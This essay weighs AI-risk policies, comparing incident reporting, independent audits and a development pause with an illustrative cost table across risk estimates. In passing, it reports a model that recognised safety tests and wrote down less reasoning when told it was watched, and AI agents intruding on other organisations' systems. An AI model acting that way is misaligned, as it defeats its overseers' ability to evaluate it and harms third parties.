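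The principle can also work against the developer. A company that releases a dangerous system because of its own controversial belief that the system is safe imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. Aviation regulators make manufacturers show that their aircraft are safe. But few new technologies would survive if their makers had to prove them harmless. The US government once restricted encryption software because criminals could use it, and the same technology later made online banking possible. It seems best for the burden of proof to grow with the severity of the restriction, so that a government needs little evidence to require a report and a lot to forbid a release. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly set a higher bar for more extraordinary policies.

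The two sides also disagree about which mistake is worse, because each believes that the other's would be harder to undo. A government can lift a needless restriction but can't undo a catastrophe, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that lifting restrictions would be so easy. They fear that governments would need ever greater powers to keep AI out of the wrong hands, and that a few companies would end up controlling it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 team's reply for AI Futures Project, argues that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, after which experience with earlier technologies will be a poor guide.

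Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise between the two worldviews would work. Limiting who can build powerful AI might help to contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power, while spreading AI widely would distribute power but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. They also warn that mixing the worldviews may lead to inconsistent beliefs. But people can support the same law without sharing any beliefs about the future.

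People who disagree about AI risk can still support some of the same policies. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (*Asterisk*, 2025) is a joint statement by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, and three AI 2027 authors. Both sides wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test AI systems during and after training, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection. They also agreed that nobody should give today's AI control over critical systems. The statement did not call for limits on AI development.

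A person's belief about the danger also does not determine their view of such limits. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that because AI is unlike earlier technologies, the United States must not slow the development of its defences.

### Three policies at three estimates

Suppose a government expects the developer to release its system immediately unless the government intervenes. Without intervention, the expected loss from a catastrophe is 1 under Model A, 10 under Model B and 50 under Model C. The government is considering three policies, and all the figures for them are invented.

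Incident reporting costs 0.1, saves 0.15 by preventing everyday failures, and removes 2% of the danger of catastrophe. Independent audits cost 0.5, save 0.2, and remove 20% of the danger. A pause in development loses 4 through delayed benefits. It removes 30% of the danger if it works but raises the danger by 10% if it backfires. The table gives the net gain from each policy compared with doing nothing.

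| Policy | No risk | Model A (0.1%) | Model B (1%) | Model C (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| Independent audits | −0.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 | 9.7 |
| Pause that works | −4 | −3.7 | −1 | 11 |
| Pause that backfires | −4 | −4.1 | −5 | −9 |

Incident reporting is worthwhile at every estimate of AI risk because it also helps with ordinary harms. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems in 2026. A government that hears of such an intrusion quickly can warn other possible victims, whether or not AI could ever threaten humanity. Reports would also help show how attackers actually use AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor complain is poorly understood.

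Reporting has drawbacks beyond paperwork. A leaked report could reveal an unrepaired flaw to attackers, and a company that expects punishment for bad news may stop looking for problems. The policy is also easy to agree on partly because it does little. It would not reassure someone who believes Model C, under which it reduces the expected loss only from 50 units to 49.

**Independent audits** are worthwhile if the risk is above 0.15%, so they produce a small net loss under Model A and a much larger net gain under the other two. Support for them has grown. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed to do so. But the expense would burden small developers most and could add to the concentration that Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

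The gain also depends on what auditors can detect and what happens when they find a problem. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, describes safety tests in which OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Under Model B, audits need to remove only 3% of the danger to be worthwhile, but an audit that the developer may ignore might not achieve even that.

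If auditors could block a release, they would probably remove more of the danger, but the audit would work like a licence. Narayanan and Kapoor support audits but are wary of governments approving each new system. The two sides may therefore stop agreeing when someone has to decide what happens after a failed audit.

**A pause** is the policy people disagree about most, and they don't all mean the same thing by it. Amodei wants companies to slow down when safeguards can't keep pace, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), some of the people who wrote AI 2027 want the approach to superintelligence to take many years, perhaps a decade. Rodriguez and Cox describe a proposal called Plan A, which would allow a pause to continue indefinitely if nobody learned how to make AI reliably act as people intend.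 The cost of 4 might fit a short delay but would be far too low for an indefinite one. In all these versions, people could keep using existing AI and would lose only the benefits of more powerful systems.

A pause can backfire if a less careful rival uses the time to take the lead. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying the United States must stay ahead of China. A company that pauses alone also loses customers and researchers to its competitors, so Rodriguez argues for a coordinated slowdown. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, the software executive Maya Mikhailov points out that the leading companies could profit from a slowdown, because most business customers don't use the newest systems. New rules might also hurt their cheaper competitors. This is a good reason not to let the leading companies write the rules, but it doesn't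 show that a pause would fail to reduce the danger.

The table shows that a high estimate of the risk is not enough to justify a pause. A pause that backfires does the most damage under Model C, so the people who fear AI most also have the most reason to ask whether a pause would work. Under Model C, the government should pause only if the chance of backfiring is below 55%, and under Model B it shouldn't pause at all, because even a successful pause would do more harm than it prevents. Hendrix reports five polls in which between 55% and 77% of Americans said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Those polls help answer the objection that a pause would lack public consent, but they aren't evidence about whether it would backfire.

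The results also depend on what the developer would do without a policy. A third reader of the 2024 essay pointed out that people can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming nobody tries to deflect it, but AI has no such baseline. Companies try to make AI controllable anyway, because customers want products that do what they are told. If the developer would have used safeguards that remove 90% of the danger, audits are worthwhile only if p is above 1.5%, and an effective pause is worthwhile only if p is above about 13%. Two people who agree on p can therefore disagree about a pause if only one of them expects developers to be careful without it.

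A government could also prepare for a pause without starting one, for example by tracking advanced chips and hiring people who can check whether companies comply. Suppose preparing reduces the policy's value by 0.2, the three models are equally likely, and a clear warning will appear in time if Model C is right and not otherwise. Assuming the pause works in both cases, waiting for the warning is worth 3.5 and pausing at once is worth 2.1. Waiting remains better as long as the warning has at least a 63% chance of arriving in time. Success rates on AISI's hardest network test jumped without warning, so a government can't assume the chance is that high.
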